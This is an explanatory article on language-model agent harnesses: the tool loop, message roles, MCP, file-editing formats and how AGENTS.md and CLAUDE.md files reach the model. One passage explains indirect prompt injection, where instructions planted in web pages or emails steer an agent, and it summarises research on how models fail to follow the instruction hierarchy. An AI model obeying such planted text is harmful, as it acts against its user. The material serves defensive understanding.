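# How tools, AGENTS.md files and skill packages shape what a language-model agent does

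## What an agent harness is

An agent harness is the software around a language model that lets the model act on files, programs and websites. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used examples. A programmer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the program reads files, runs commands and edits code until it finishes or someone stops it. The model writes the text at each step. The harness assembles the model's input, carries out or blocks the actions its output calls for, and ends the run. Users can change an agent's behavior without changing the model by adding tools, writing a project instruction file such as AGENTS.md, or installing skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of task.

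### From text generator to agent

A language model by itself only continues text. Software splits the input into tokens (numbered fragments of words), the model produces more tokens, and software turns those back into text. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a bare model has no memory between calls and no loop. It can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program.

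A language model without tools may give good advice about fixing a bug, but it cannot open the code, so the user has to pass information between the two. In *My AI Adoption Journey*, the developer Mitchell Hashimoto (2026) described how frustrating it was, in existing projects, to copy code and command output into the chat window and back, and to repeatedly tell the model it was wrong.

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, says a harness must add four things to a model and considers what happens without each one. Without a loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model can neither see the repository nor change it. Without context management, the record of earlier steps grows until the useful parts are hard to find. Without controls, such as a step limit or an automatic test, the system may report a success that never happened, with nothing to catch the error.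 Macedo requires at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience, such as a block on the delete command rather than an instruction not to delete files.

A harness can be small. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses for *Harness Engineering*. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines of Python, consisting of a loop, one tool that runs shell commands, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its developers report scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub, in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times larger, although the scores come from different models and dates. The extra code in the larger systems mostly provides safety checks, error recovery, cost control and ways for users to extend the program.

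### The agent loop

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, write one pass through the loop in two lines:

$$T_i = M(C_i; \mathcal{T})$$

$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; \mathcal{E})$$

At step $i$, the model $M$ reads the context $C_i$, which is all the text it sees at that point, and the set of available tools $\mathcal{T}$. It returns the tool calls $T_i$, each a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. In the second line, $\mathrm{exec}$ stands for the harness carrying out those calls in the environment $\mathcal{E}$, which includes the files, the terminal and anything else the tools can reach. Adding the results to $C_i$ gives $C_{i+1}$, the context for the next step.

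Suppose a small Python project has a function that adds up the items on an invoice, and its test fails. The starting context $C_1$ holds the harness's built-in instructions, the tool descriptions, the project's instruction file and the user's request to fix the test.

1. The model returns a call to run the tests. The harness runs them and appends the output: for three items costing 10, 20 and 30, the test expected 60 and got 30.
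2. Reading $C_2$, which now includes that error, the model asks for the file `invoice.py`. The harness appends its contents, and they show that the function's loop stops one item early.
3. The model returns two calls, one to correct the loop and one to run the tests again. The harness checks that it may edit the file, makes the change, runs the tests and appends the result, which is a pass.

The model then reads $C_4$ and returns a short message to the user with no tool call in it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex repeats the cycle until the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user instead. A model can stop requesting tools while the bug is still there, so the second test run in step 3 gives the user a reason to believe the message. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar job that also ends with the tests being run again after the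 edit.

The model has no memory between steps, so Codex resends the entire conversation with every request. The total amount of data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. Providers reduce the repeated computation with prompt caching, which reuses earlier results for any opening stretch of text that has not changed since the last request. Bolin notes that this works only for an exact match from the beginning, so changing the list of tools partway through a session can force the provider to process the conversation again.

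The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, and in Bolin's account it covers the output as well as the input. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls while answering one request, and every file it reads uses some of that space. When the total passes a threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items that represents it, a process called compaction. The union sign in the formula is therefore a simplification, because real harnesses remove text as well as add it. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a Claude Code conversation can be lost when the conversation is summarised, and recommends keeping lasting rules in the instruction file.

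### Message roles and the instruction hierarchy

A harness sends the model a series of messages, each with a *role*, a label that marks how much authority its contents have. Li and colleagues describe every source of context as a triple, $S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$, where $s_k$ is the text, $\rho_k$ its role and $\sigma_k$ its scope. Scope is how widely the source applies, whether to one session, one project, or everything a user does.

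OpenAI assigns each message one of five roles, listed here from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. System messages contain the model provider's rules, and developer messages contain the application developer's rules. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier output, and tool messages contain the results of tool calls. Anthropic and Google use four roles in much the same way.

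Providers train models to rank instructions by these roles because the text in a context comes from people with very different levels of authority. For example, anyone could have written a web page that an agent fetches. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an *instruction hierarchy* to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, and gives the example of a system message that forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the model should refuse.

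Their general rule works by narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $K_i$ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting from the most trusted. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap K_i & \text{if some reply lies in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the PIN case, the system message allows only replies that omit the number. None of those replies can satisfy the user's request, so the request no longer applies. If the user had asked for an answer in French, many replies would have met both demands, and the user's instruction would still apply.

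To teach this, Guo and colleagues had one model write conflicting low-priority messages while GPT-5-Mini learned to resist them. A short program graded each answer. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. However, the model's win rate in a general chat comparison fell from 71% to 66%. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data has a similar effect, because in recorded conversations the model mostly follows the text in system and user messages.

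The result is a learned tendency, and it can fail. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow its own ranking. Failures can be large in other companies' models. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 openly downloadable models with instructions that no single reply could satisfy, varying only how each instruction arrived. In every model of Alibaba's Qwen family, a policy placed first in the system message lost most of its conflicts with later lines. In gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained on the ranking, the policy won most of the conflicts in which the model acted on either instruction. Even in gpt-oss, the system position gave no clear advantage. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file to write, every model tested followed the policy more often when it came as a labelled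 user message than when it was in the system or developer message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. By a keyword count, fewer than 3% of the replies that picked a side mentioned a conflict or hedged, so the user would seldom have noticed one.

This weakness matters most when an agent reads text from strangers. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent asked to summarise a soup recipe might end its summary with a poem about cats because the recipe page contained an instruction to write one.

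Filtering out instructions is difficult because, according to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the rest of the context. In the paper's example, an agent receives an email through a tool, and its system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. Depending on the context, the same email can be only information to read or a directive to share those details, which the agent should not follow.

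### Tools, instruction files and skills

Users mostly control three kinds of material that a harness puts in front of the model: tools, instruction files and skill packages. A tool lets the agent do something, such as read a file, run a command or search the web. The model sees the tool's name, description and accepted arguments, and the harness contains the code that carries out the action. An instruction file contains standing instructions, which the harness loads whether or not they are relevant to the current task. In the invoice project, it might include the command that runs the tests and a rule against editing generated files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code delivers its version, CLAUDE.md, as a user message after the system prompt, so the file has the user's authority rather than the provider's.

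A skill is a written procedure, such as the eleven steps for publishing a new release, that the harness loads when a task calls for it. Until then, the agent has only the skill's name and a short description. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that skills make agents more consistent, because a model that has to work out a long procedure afresh each time will do it somewhat differently each time.

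Only the tools add to what the agent can do. An instruction file or the text of a skill can influence which calls the model chooses, but every resulting action still goes through a tool, including running any scripts that come with a skill. The harness can therefore block an action at that one point, whatever text prompted it.

### How the word came into use

"Harness" entered English around 1300 as a word for armour and fighting gear, and soon came to mean the straps that tie a draught animal to a cart. Long before language models existed, software testers adopted the term "test harness" for the scripts and stand-in components that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers later spoke of evaluation harnesses, and the use of the word for agents spread in early 2026.

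Bolin was already calling Codex a harness on 23 January. On 5 February Hashimoto proposed "harness engineering" as a name for the habit of responding to each agent mistake by adding a line to AGENTS.md or building a tool so that the mistake cannot recur. Six days later, the OpenAI post *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described how a small team had built a product of about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. The post did much to spread the phrase, although its body uses "harness" only once, in "evaluation harnesses". Böckeler (2026) noticed this within the week in *Harness Engineering* and wondered whether the OpenAI post's title was an afterthought inspired by Hashimoto.

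Barbaste and colleagues credit Trivedy, a writer for the software company LangChain, with popularising the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness. LangChain is best known for an agent framework, a library that a programmer imports to build an agent, whereas a harness is a finished program that the programmer works inside. None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined runs on LangChain's or any other general-purpose framework. The distinction is becoming less clear, though, because LangChain has since released its own harness and several harnesses can now be imported as libraries.

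An *evaluation harness*, such as the one for SWE-bench, gives tasks to a complete agent and grades the results, so the score depends on both the model and its agent harness. Changing the agent harness can change the score substantially. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested one harness design on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini. The original code version solved 36.0% of the tasks, while Codex solved 57.3% when given the same design as written instructions. Part of the gap may be due to a poor fit between harness and model, since the code version had been developed with Claude Opus 4.6. A model can also be trained to fit a harness. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a statement by Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, that the company trains its Codex models for the Codex harness.

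### Two senses of "small model"

Studies of agents use the term "small model" in two senses. It can mean a model in the cheaper tier of a commercial family, which customers use over the internet and cannot download. GPT-5.4-mini is one example, and GPT-5-Mini, the model that Guo and colleagues trained, is another. The term can also mean an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters, that can run on a single machine. The smaller Qwen models in the study by Laddha and colleagues, which start at 0.6 billion parameters, are small in this second sense.

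Evidence about one kind of small model transfers poorly to the other. Qwen3-8B followed a later message over the system message in more than 90% of decided conflicts, while GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction 84% of the time before its extra training. The tests differed, so the two figures don't measure the gap between the models, but they are reason enough to check which kind a study used.

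## How a harness gives a model tools

In the invoice example, the model corrected a faulty loop by calling an editing tool. That call passed through several stages, from the tool's description to the result. Any stage can go wrong, and some errors produce no message for the model to react to.

### One tool call from start to finish

Besides its name and description, a tool has a *schema*, a formal list of the arguments it accepts and the type of each. The schema for the editing tool might require the file's path, the old text and the new text.

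A schema defines the form of a request but not how to use the tool well. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a support-ticket tool that accepts any text as a due date, so "Nov 6, 2024" is as valid as "2024-11-06", even if the ticket system can read only one. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls to the definitions raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. Models also choose the wrong tool, especially when two have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

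The model usually writes its request in JSON, a text format for structured data. Sometimes it writes the text `"42"` where the schema requires the number 42. Hermes, a general-purpose harness from Nous Research, converts such values automatically, because its developers had seen open-weight models make this mistake. Repairing a request is riskier when the reply breaks off partway. Pi, a deliberately small harness, can recover arguments from incomplete JSON, but Barbaste and colleagues point out that these can satisfy the schema and still be incomplete. A request to write a 200-line file could then produce a valid file of 120 lines, so Pi also checks for truncated replies.

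Checking arguments against a schema does little for a shell command, because the command is a single line of text. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, evaluated a fuller check on 9,930 commands, a fifth of them valid and the rest altered to contain an error. The checker tested whether the shell could parse the command, whether the machine had the program, and whether the program's help text listed each option. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, always because it had missed a real option in the help text. The first two tests alone caught half of the errors without flagging any valid commands. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking commands that fail either of those tests and only warning about unfamiliar options. The whole check typically took under 3 milliseconds. Because Althoubi planted the errors, the results do not measure how often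 agents make them.

The user may not want a tool call even if it is valid, so the harness applies its permission rules to decide whether to run the call, ask the user or refuse. These rules work only if the harness's code enforces them. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, describes its edit tool to the model as returning an error if the model has not read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that tracks which files the model has read.

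A harness may run commands in ways the model doesn't expect. Mini-SWE-Agent starts a new shell for every command, so changing folders in one call doesn't affect the next. An error message gives the model something to correct. Althoubi uses the term *silent failure* for an action that takes effect in the wrong place without an error. The agent will discover it only if a later check happens to cover the damage.

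Finally, the harness adds the result to the context as a tool message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), which specifies a common standard for connecting tools, recommends giving the model any errors it can correct, such as a departure date in the past. Results can also be much longer than the answer the model needs. In one of Anthropic's examples, finding out who exceeded a travel budget brings more than 2,000 expense lines into the context, although the answer is two or three names. The model can instead write a short program that calls the tools and prints only the names. On complex research tasks, this method cut Anthropic's average token use from 43,588 to 27,297.

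### From one tool to 69

Mini-SWE-Agent's only tool runs shell commands. The model can read, search, edit and test code with it because the machine already has programs for all of these. Pi gives the model four tools by default. OpenCode has 17 built-in tools, Claude Code has 43 and Hermes has 69, although Hermes limits which ones it gives the model depending on the platform.

Specialised tools give the harness more information about what the model is about to do. When the model edits a file through a shell command, the harness receives a line of text from which it must work out which file will change. A call to an editing tool specifies the file and the change, so the harness can show the user a preview or refuse the call before the file changes. Claude Code instructs the model to prefer specialised tools over the shell, partly so that users can review its work. Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding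 agent, analyses the structure of each shell command before running it, which recovers some of the same information. Specialised tools take more work to develop, and their definitions take up space in the context window.

### Editing a file

Claude Code edits files by exact match. The model quotes the text it wants to replace, and the harness makes the change only if that text occurs exactly once in the file. According to *CODESTRUCT* (2026), when such an edit fails, it is typically because the text occurs several times or because the model's copy has different spacing. If `total = 0` appeared in two functions of `invoice.py`, the model would have to quote a neighbouring line as well.

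Fuzzy matching also accepts text that is nearly the same. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a chain of nine matching methods, tried in order until one succeeds. It starts with an exact match, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, then looks for a block with the same first and last lines and a roughly similar middle. Later methods ignore indentation or compare the surrounding context. Hermes and OpenCode use similar chains of nine. Google's Gemini CLI has a shorter chain, and if every method fails, the harness asks a language model to repair the quoted text.

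Althoubi compared editing formats on 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each edit had a known correct result. To simulate a file that changes after the agent has read it, Althoubi altered the indentation or added and removed lines above the place to be edited.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silently wrong, file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
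| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Fuzzy text match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Diff (changed lines with their surroundings) | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Line numbers are the most dangerous format, because adding one line near the top of a file moves everything below it. Fuzzy matching recovered almost every edit, but its silent error rate rose to 39.3% when one edit changed several separate places, since each place had less surrounding text to match. The zero silent error rate for exact text also depends on the harness refusing ambiguous matches. When Althoubi's program took the first match instead, 2.0% of the exact-text edits went wrong silently. After a refused edit, the agent usually needs another step to read the file again and retry, but this is much less harmful than a corrupted file that nobody notices.

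Some harnesses change the editing tool to suit the model. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, has 13 edit formats and chooses among them by model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) explains that it does this because some models work better with diffs and others with search-and-replace blocks. OpenCode gives OpenAI's GPT models a version of Codex's patch tool in place of the tools that replace quoted text. OpenAI trains its Codex models for the Codex harness, so they probably handle that format best.

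Between April and July 2026, Mistral Vibe replaced its search-and-replace tool with an exact-matching tool. Barbaste and colleagues see this as evidence that stronger models need less tolerance from their tools. This is weak evidence, because the old tool never applied inexact edits and used similarity only to suggest close matches in its error messages.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a shared standard for connecting harnesses to services such as GitHub and Slack. A service's developers write a program called an MCP server, and any harness that supports MCP can use it. Without a shared standard, the developers of each harness would have to write their own connection to every service. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied support MCP.

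The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives the names, descriptions and schemas of the server's tools, which it can then show to the model. When the model chooses a tool, the harness sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments, and the server returns the result. Both the first version of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) and the current one recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

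The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions. Each request now carries everything the server needs to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. If a tool has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, the server returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. Servers should now also list their tools in a constant order so that the harness can reuse cached computation. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads had quadrupled that year.

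When a harness connects to a server, the model reads text written by the server's author. The specification requires harnesses to distrust a server's annotations, which are notes on how a tool behaves, unless they trust the server itself. Two servers may each offer a tool called `search`, so the specification recommends adding a prefix to tell them apart.

### Loading definitions on demand

MCP made it easy to connect hundreds of tools, and their definitions began to fill the context window. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that tool definitions at PayPal took up 140,200 tokens, or 70.1% of a 200,000-token window, before any user request. By Anthropic's count, an ordinary set of five servers with 58 tools takes about 55,000 tokens. The model also chooses less accurately when it has more tools. According to Anthropic's current *Tool search tool* documentation,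 accuracy starts to fall at between 30 and 50 tools.

Many harnesses therefore hide most definitions until the model looks for them. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool and a few tools it uses often. If it needs to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub, it searches for "github", and the service adds up to five matching definitions to the conversation by default. The new definitions come after the existing text, so the cached opening remains usable. In Anthropic's example setup, search cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700. In internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%.

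Codex and Hermes have their own versions of tool search. Hermes hides the definitions of MCP and plugin tools only when they would take up more than 10% of the context window. Claude Code has tool search on by default, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), older models and some third-party deployments still load all tool definitions at the start.

Searching for tools adds a step, and the search can miss the right tool. Anthropic's search matches words in a tool's name, description and arguments, so a tool described only as "Execute order query" may not turn up when the model looks for customer purchases. A search with no matches returns an empty list rather than an error, and the model may conclude that no such tool exists. Anthropic advises against using search with fewer than ten tools.

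### How much the harness contributes

Comparing finished agents cannot show which part of a harness helped, because the agents usually differ in many ways. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first compares two whole harnesses, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenCode, using the same models and tasks. It uses five models each from the Qwen and DeepSeek families and three benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro (repairing reported bugs), ProgramBench (rebuilding a program by observing how the original behaves) and GitTaskBench (using existing repositories to complete varied tasks).

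On a sample of 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over Mini-SWE-Agent shrank from 6 percentage points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only two tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3% against 33.7%). On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that strong models already know the fairly fixed routine of bug repair, perhaps from training on similar tasks, whereas on open-ended work a model needs some skill to make use of a complex harness.

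They then added components to Mini-SWE-Agent one at a time and ran each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The tool registry gave the model separate tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files. Planning gave it a task list to maintain, and skills gave it written procedures to load when needed. Context compression saved long outputs to files and shortened old history. A *subagent* is a second run of the model that handles part of the job with a fresh context. Hu and colleagues tried general subagents for the usual stages of software development, and task-specific ones that studied the original program's behavior, compared it with the new version and reviewed the final submission.

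| Added to Mini-SWE-Agent | Score, Qwen3.7-Max | Score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Input tokens, Qwen3.7-Max | Input tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.88 | 45.14 | 4.0 million | 10.1 million |
| Tool registry | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8% | +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7% | −10% |
| Planning | small gain | small gain | +21% | +4% |
| On-demand skills | gain | larger gain | +13% | +3% |
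| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54% | −77% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10% | +52% |
| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16% | +7% |

Hu and colleagues think compression hurt performance because it removed requirements and debugging details that the agent still needed. The agents also stopped much earlier with compression on. Qwen3.7-Max took 62 steps on average instead of 104, so part of the token saving came from doing less work. ProgramBench tasks are unusually long and detailed, so compression may do less harm on other tasks.

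The task-specific subagents succeeded partly because they were designed for this kind of task. They helped the agent test the original program a sensible number of times. Hu and colleagues give two examples for the full harness. On one task, Mini-SWE-Agent ran the original 133 times and passed 24.68% of the tests, while the agent with all components ran it 43 times and passed 68.17%. On the other, Mini-SWE-Agent ran it only 3 times and passed 61.74%, while the agent with all components ran it 45 times and passed 75.18%.

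The gains overlap, since the tool registry and the task-specific subagents, each added alone, raised scores by a combined total greater than the full harness's gain. The full harness also includes the two components that lowered scores on their own, and no listed configuration omits only those two. Even so, it came within about two points of Claude Code, which scored 52.33 with Qwen3.7-Max and 52.76 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

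## How AGENTS.md files reach the model

Most of the components that Hu and colleagues added to Mini-SWE-Agent required programming, but a developer can write an instruction file such as AGENTS.md in plain text. The developer writes down how to run the tests or which folders to leave alone, and the harness copies that text into the model's context. Harnesses differ in which files they look for, when they load them and which message role they assign to the text, so the same file can affect two agents differently.

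### One format in place of many

At first, each harness used a different file name. Claude Code read `CLAUDE.md`, Google's Gemini CLI read `GEMINI.md`, the Cursor editor read `.cursorrules`, and GitHub Copilot read `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. A team that used several of these programs had to keep several copies of the same rules in sync.

AGENTS.md is a common name and format for such files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) dates its formal definition to August 2025. Copilot's coding agent adopted it on 28 August and continued to accept the older files (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*, 2025). According to the format's website, more than 60,000 public repositories use it. The Agentic AI Foundation publishes advice on writing AGENTS.md files, including Kearns's *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (2026).

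Not every harness looks for AGENTS.md first. Claude Code could not read it directly until version 2.1.277. Before that, users created a CLAUDE.md that imported AGENTS.md or linked one file name to the other. Gemini CLI still looks for GEMINI.md unless the user adds AGENTS.md to its settings. Google stopped serving Gemini CLI to individual subscribers and free users on 18 June 2026, as Lyalin and Mullen (2026) had announced in *An important update*, but enterprise customers and people with paid API keys can still use it. Its successor, Antigravity CLI, reads AGENTS.md from the project folder, according to Flutter's *Antigravity CLI*.

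### What the files contain

An AGENTS.md file has no required sections. Kearns describes the format as ordinary Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists) and says the official guidance only suggests topics, such as project structure, build commands, testing and security.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) brings together surveys of what developers write in agent instruction files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and found mostly build and test commands, implementation details and architecture descriptions. The architecture was described in 68.1% of the files, while security and performance seldom came up. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found no settled structure in the AGENTS.md files of 466 projects. In another survey, which covered 22,854 popular projects on GitHub, about a quarter (26.3%)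 had instructions for agents, and developers gave no reason for 74% of the individual directives.

Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules and surveyed 99 practitioners. They found that people changed the rules in these files mainly to correct AI errors, usually by adding another prohibition. Other researchers found that developers rarely remove old instructions, so the files grow.

A useful entry records something that a competent newcomer would get wrong. In Kearns's example, the AGENTS.md of Kubo, an open-source Go project, requires `make build` because only the project's build file supplies certain necessary settings. An experienced Go programmer would probably have run the usual `go build`.

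The harness does not check whether what an AGENTS.md file says is true. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in such instructions across 3,346 projects. They could not find the file or folder in about 5% of cases, but after reviewing samples by hand they estimated that only 2.2% of mentions were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files. Rules about which part of a program may import which were much less reliable. The code already broke 33 of 184 such rules on the day the developers wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken, so an agent working in such a project sees code that contradicts its instructions.

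### Which files the harness finds

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out the procedure in Codex, which runs once, at the start of a session:

1. In the user's own Codex folder, normally `~/.codex`, the harness takes `AGENTS.override.md` if there is one and otherwise `AGENTS.md`. This text applies to every project.
2. It then finds the project root, usually the top folder of the Git repository, and works down to the folder where the user started the session. From each folder on the way it takes at most one file, again preferring the override.
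3. It joins the texts in that order, from the most general to the most specific.

The search stops at the starting folder, so if a user starts Codex at the top of a repository, the harness does not load the AGENTS.md files in the folders below.

Claude Code also loads the general files first, but keeps loading files during the session. According to Anthropic, it starts with any file that the user's organisation has installed on the machine, then loads the user's personal CLAUDE.md, then every CLAUDE.md from the top of the file system down to the starting folder. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only when the model reads, writes or edits another file there.

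Claude Code reads AGENTS.md in the same folders, but by default only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the starting folder or above it. The user's personal file does not count for this check, but `CLAUDE.local.md`, a file for private notes on one project, does. If a developer adds a `CLAUDE.local.md` to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code stops loading the shared instructions for them unless they change a setting to make it read both. Claude Code also never reads `AGENTS.override.md`, so a team that keeps exceptions there for Codex has to repeat them elsewhere for colleagues who use Claude Code.

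Gemini CLI loads a personal file, then the files in the workspace folders and their parents. When a tool touches a file, it also looks in that file's folder and the folders above it, up to a folder the user trusts. Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* calls this just-in-time loading. An earlier build that Li and colleagues examined also searched up to 200 subfolders at launch, so it could load a file from a folder the user had never opened.

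### When two files conflict

According to Kearns, the official guidance is that the AGENTS.md nearest to the file being edited takes precedence over those further away, and an explicit request from the user takes precedence over all of them.

Harness code enforces very little of this. Codex leaves out AGENTS.md when the same folder contains an override file. All three harnesses join the texts from different folders one after another, so the model reads both instructions when they conflict. OpenAI describes the nearer file as overriding the earlier one because it comes later in the combined text, but Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either of two contradictory instructions.

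A developer can make it easier for the model to choose between conflicting instructions by naming the one to replace. For example, OpenAI's sample file for a payments team has the line "Use `make test-payments` instead of `npm test`". For rules that must hold every time, Anthropic recommends using a permission setting or a hook instead of the instruction file. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as after every edit.

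### An example with three files

Suppose the invoice code from the earlier example is part of a larger project called `shop`, which has no CLAUDE.md. Three instruction files bear on it:

- The user's personal file: "Ask before adding a dependency."
- `shop/AGENTS.md`: "Run `pytest` before finishing."
- `shop/billing/AGENTS.md`: "Run `make test-billing` instead of `pytest`."

When the user asks the agent to correct a total in `billing/invoice.py`, the instructions the model has depend on the harness and the folder where the agent starts.

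| Harness and starting folder | Files in the context at launch | Added after the model opens `billing/invoice.py` |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in `shop` | Personal, root | Billing |
| Gemini CLI set to read AGENTS.md, in `shop` | Personal, root | Billing |
| Codex, in `shop` | Personal, root | Nothing |
| Codex, in `shop/billing` | Personal, root, billing | Nothing |

In Claude Code, the context at launch holds the built-in system prompt, the two files and the user's request. After the first step, it also holds the model's call to read `invoice.py`, its contents and the billing instructions. The model has now read two test commands, and the later one explicitly replaces the earlier one.

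When Codex is started in `shop`, it has only the first command. It will run `pytest`, and nothing in the session will show that a better instruction existed unless the model opens the billing file itself. The nearest-file rule fails here because the harness never loaded the nearest file. A team can avoid this by starting Codex in the folder it will work in or by mentioning the billing command in the root file. Kearns recommends testing nested files with each agent a team uses, because harnesses discover and combine them differently.

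### Size limits and long sessions

By default, Codex stops adding project instructions when their combined size reaches 32 KiB, or about 8,000 tokens of English text. It starts at the root, so a long root file can use up the limit before Codex gets to the more specific files. Users can raise the limit.

Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in full at launch, but skips the file entirely if it exceeds 4 MiB. A file just under that limit would roughly fill even the one-million-token context window of the newest Claude models, so the practical limit is how well the model follows a long file. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines and warns that longer files reduce adherence. Moving instructions into rules that apply only to certain files helps, because those rules load only when the model works on a matching file. Splitting a file into several that import one another does not, because the harness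 loads them all together.

Files that Claude Code loads during a session have tighter limits. With a 200,000-token context window, the model receives at most the first 40,000 characters of a subfolder's CLAUDE.md, followed by a note that it can read the rest. Instructions past that point have no effect unless the model opens the file.

When a harness compacts a long conversation, a file's location determines whether it stays in the context in full. Claude Code rereads the project's root CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back in full. Anthropic explains that files from subfolders are part of the conversation, so compaction summarises them with the rest. They return only when the model next works on a file in their folder. If `shop` used CLAUDE.md files, the billing command could be missing just when the agent had finished editing and was about to run the tests. Anthropic recommends moving any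 rule that must last into the root file.

### Role and scope

The triple that Li and colleagues use for any source of context, $(s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$, separates the text of an instruction from its role and its scope. They rank the scopes from widest to narrowest:

$$\sigma_{\text{user}} > \sigma_{\text{project}} > \sigma_{\text{session}}$$

In Claude Code, moving an instruction between the prompt and a CLAUDE.md file changes its scope but not its role. If a user types "never push to the main branch" into a session, the instruction has the user role and applies only until the session ends. In the project's CLAUDE.md, it has project scope and applies to everyone who works on the repository with Claude Code. In the user's personal CLAUDE.md, it applies to that user's sessions in every project.

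The same AGENTS.md file can have different roles in different harnesses. Li and colleagues traced the file's role in the source code of twelve harnesses, then ran each one to confirm what it sent to the model. In the versions they tested, five of the harnesses handle the file as follows.

| Harness | Project file | Message role |
|---|---|---|
| Codex 0.120.0 | AGENTS.md | User |
| Claude Code 2.1.88 | CLAUDE.md | User |
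| OpenCode 1.4.3 | AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or CONTEXT.md | Developer |
| Gemini CLI 0.39.0 (nightly build) | GEMINI.md | System, or user with just-in-time loading |
| Cline 3.77.0 | AGENTS.md or `.clinerules` | System |

Only OpenAI's interface has a separate developer role, so OpenCode has to send the AGENTS.md file under a different role when it runs a model from Anthropic or Google.

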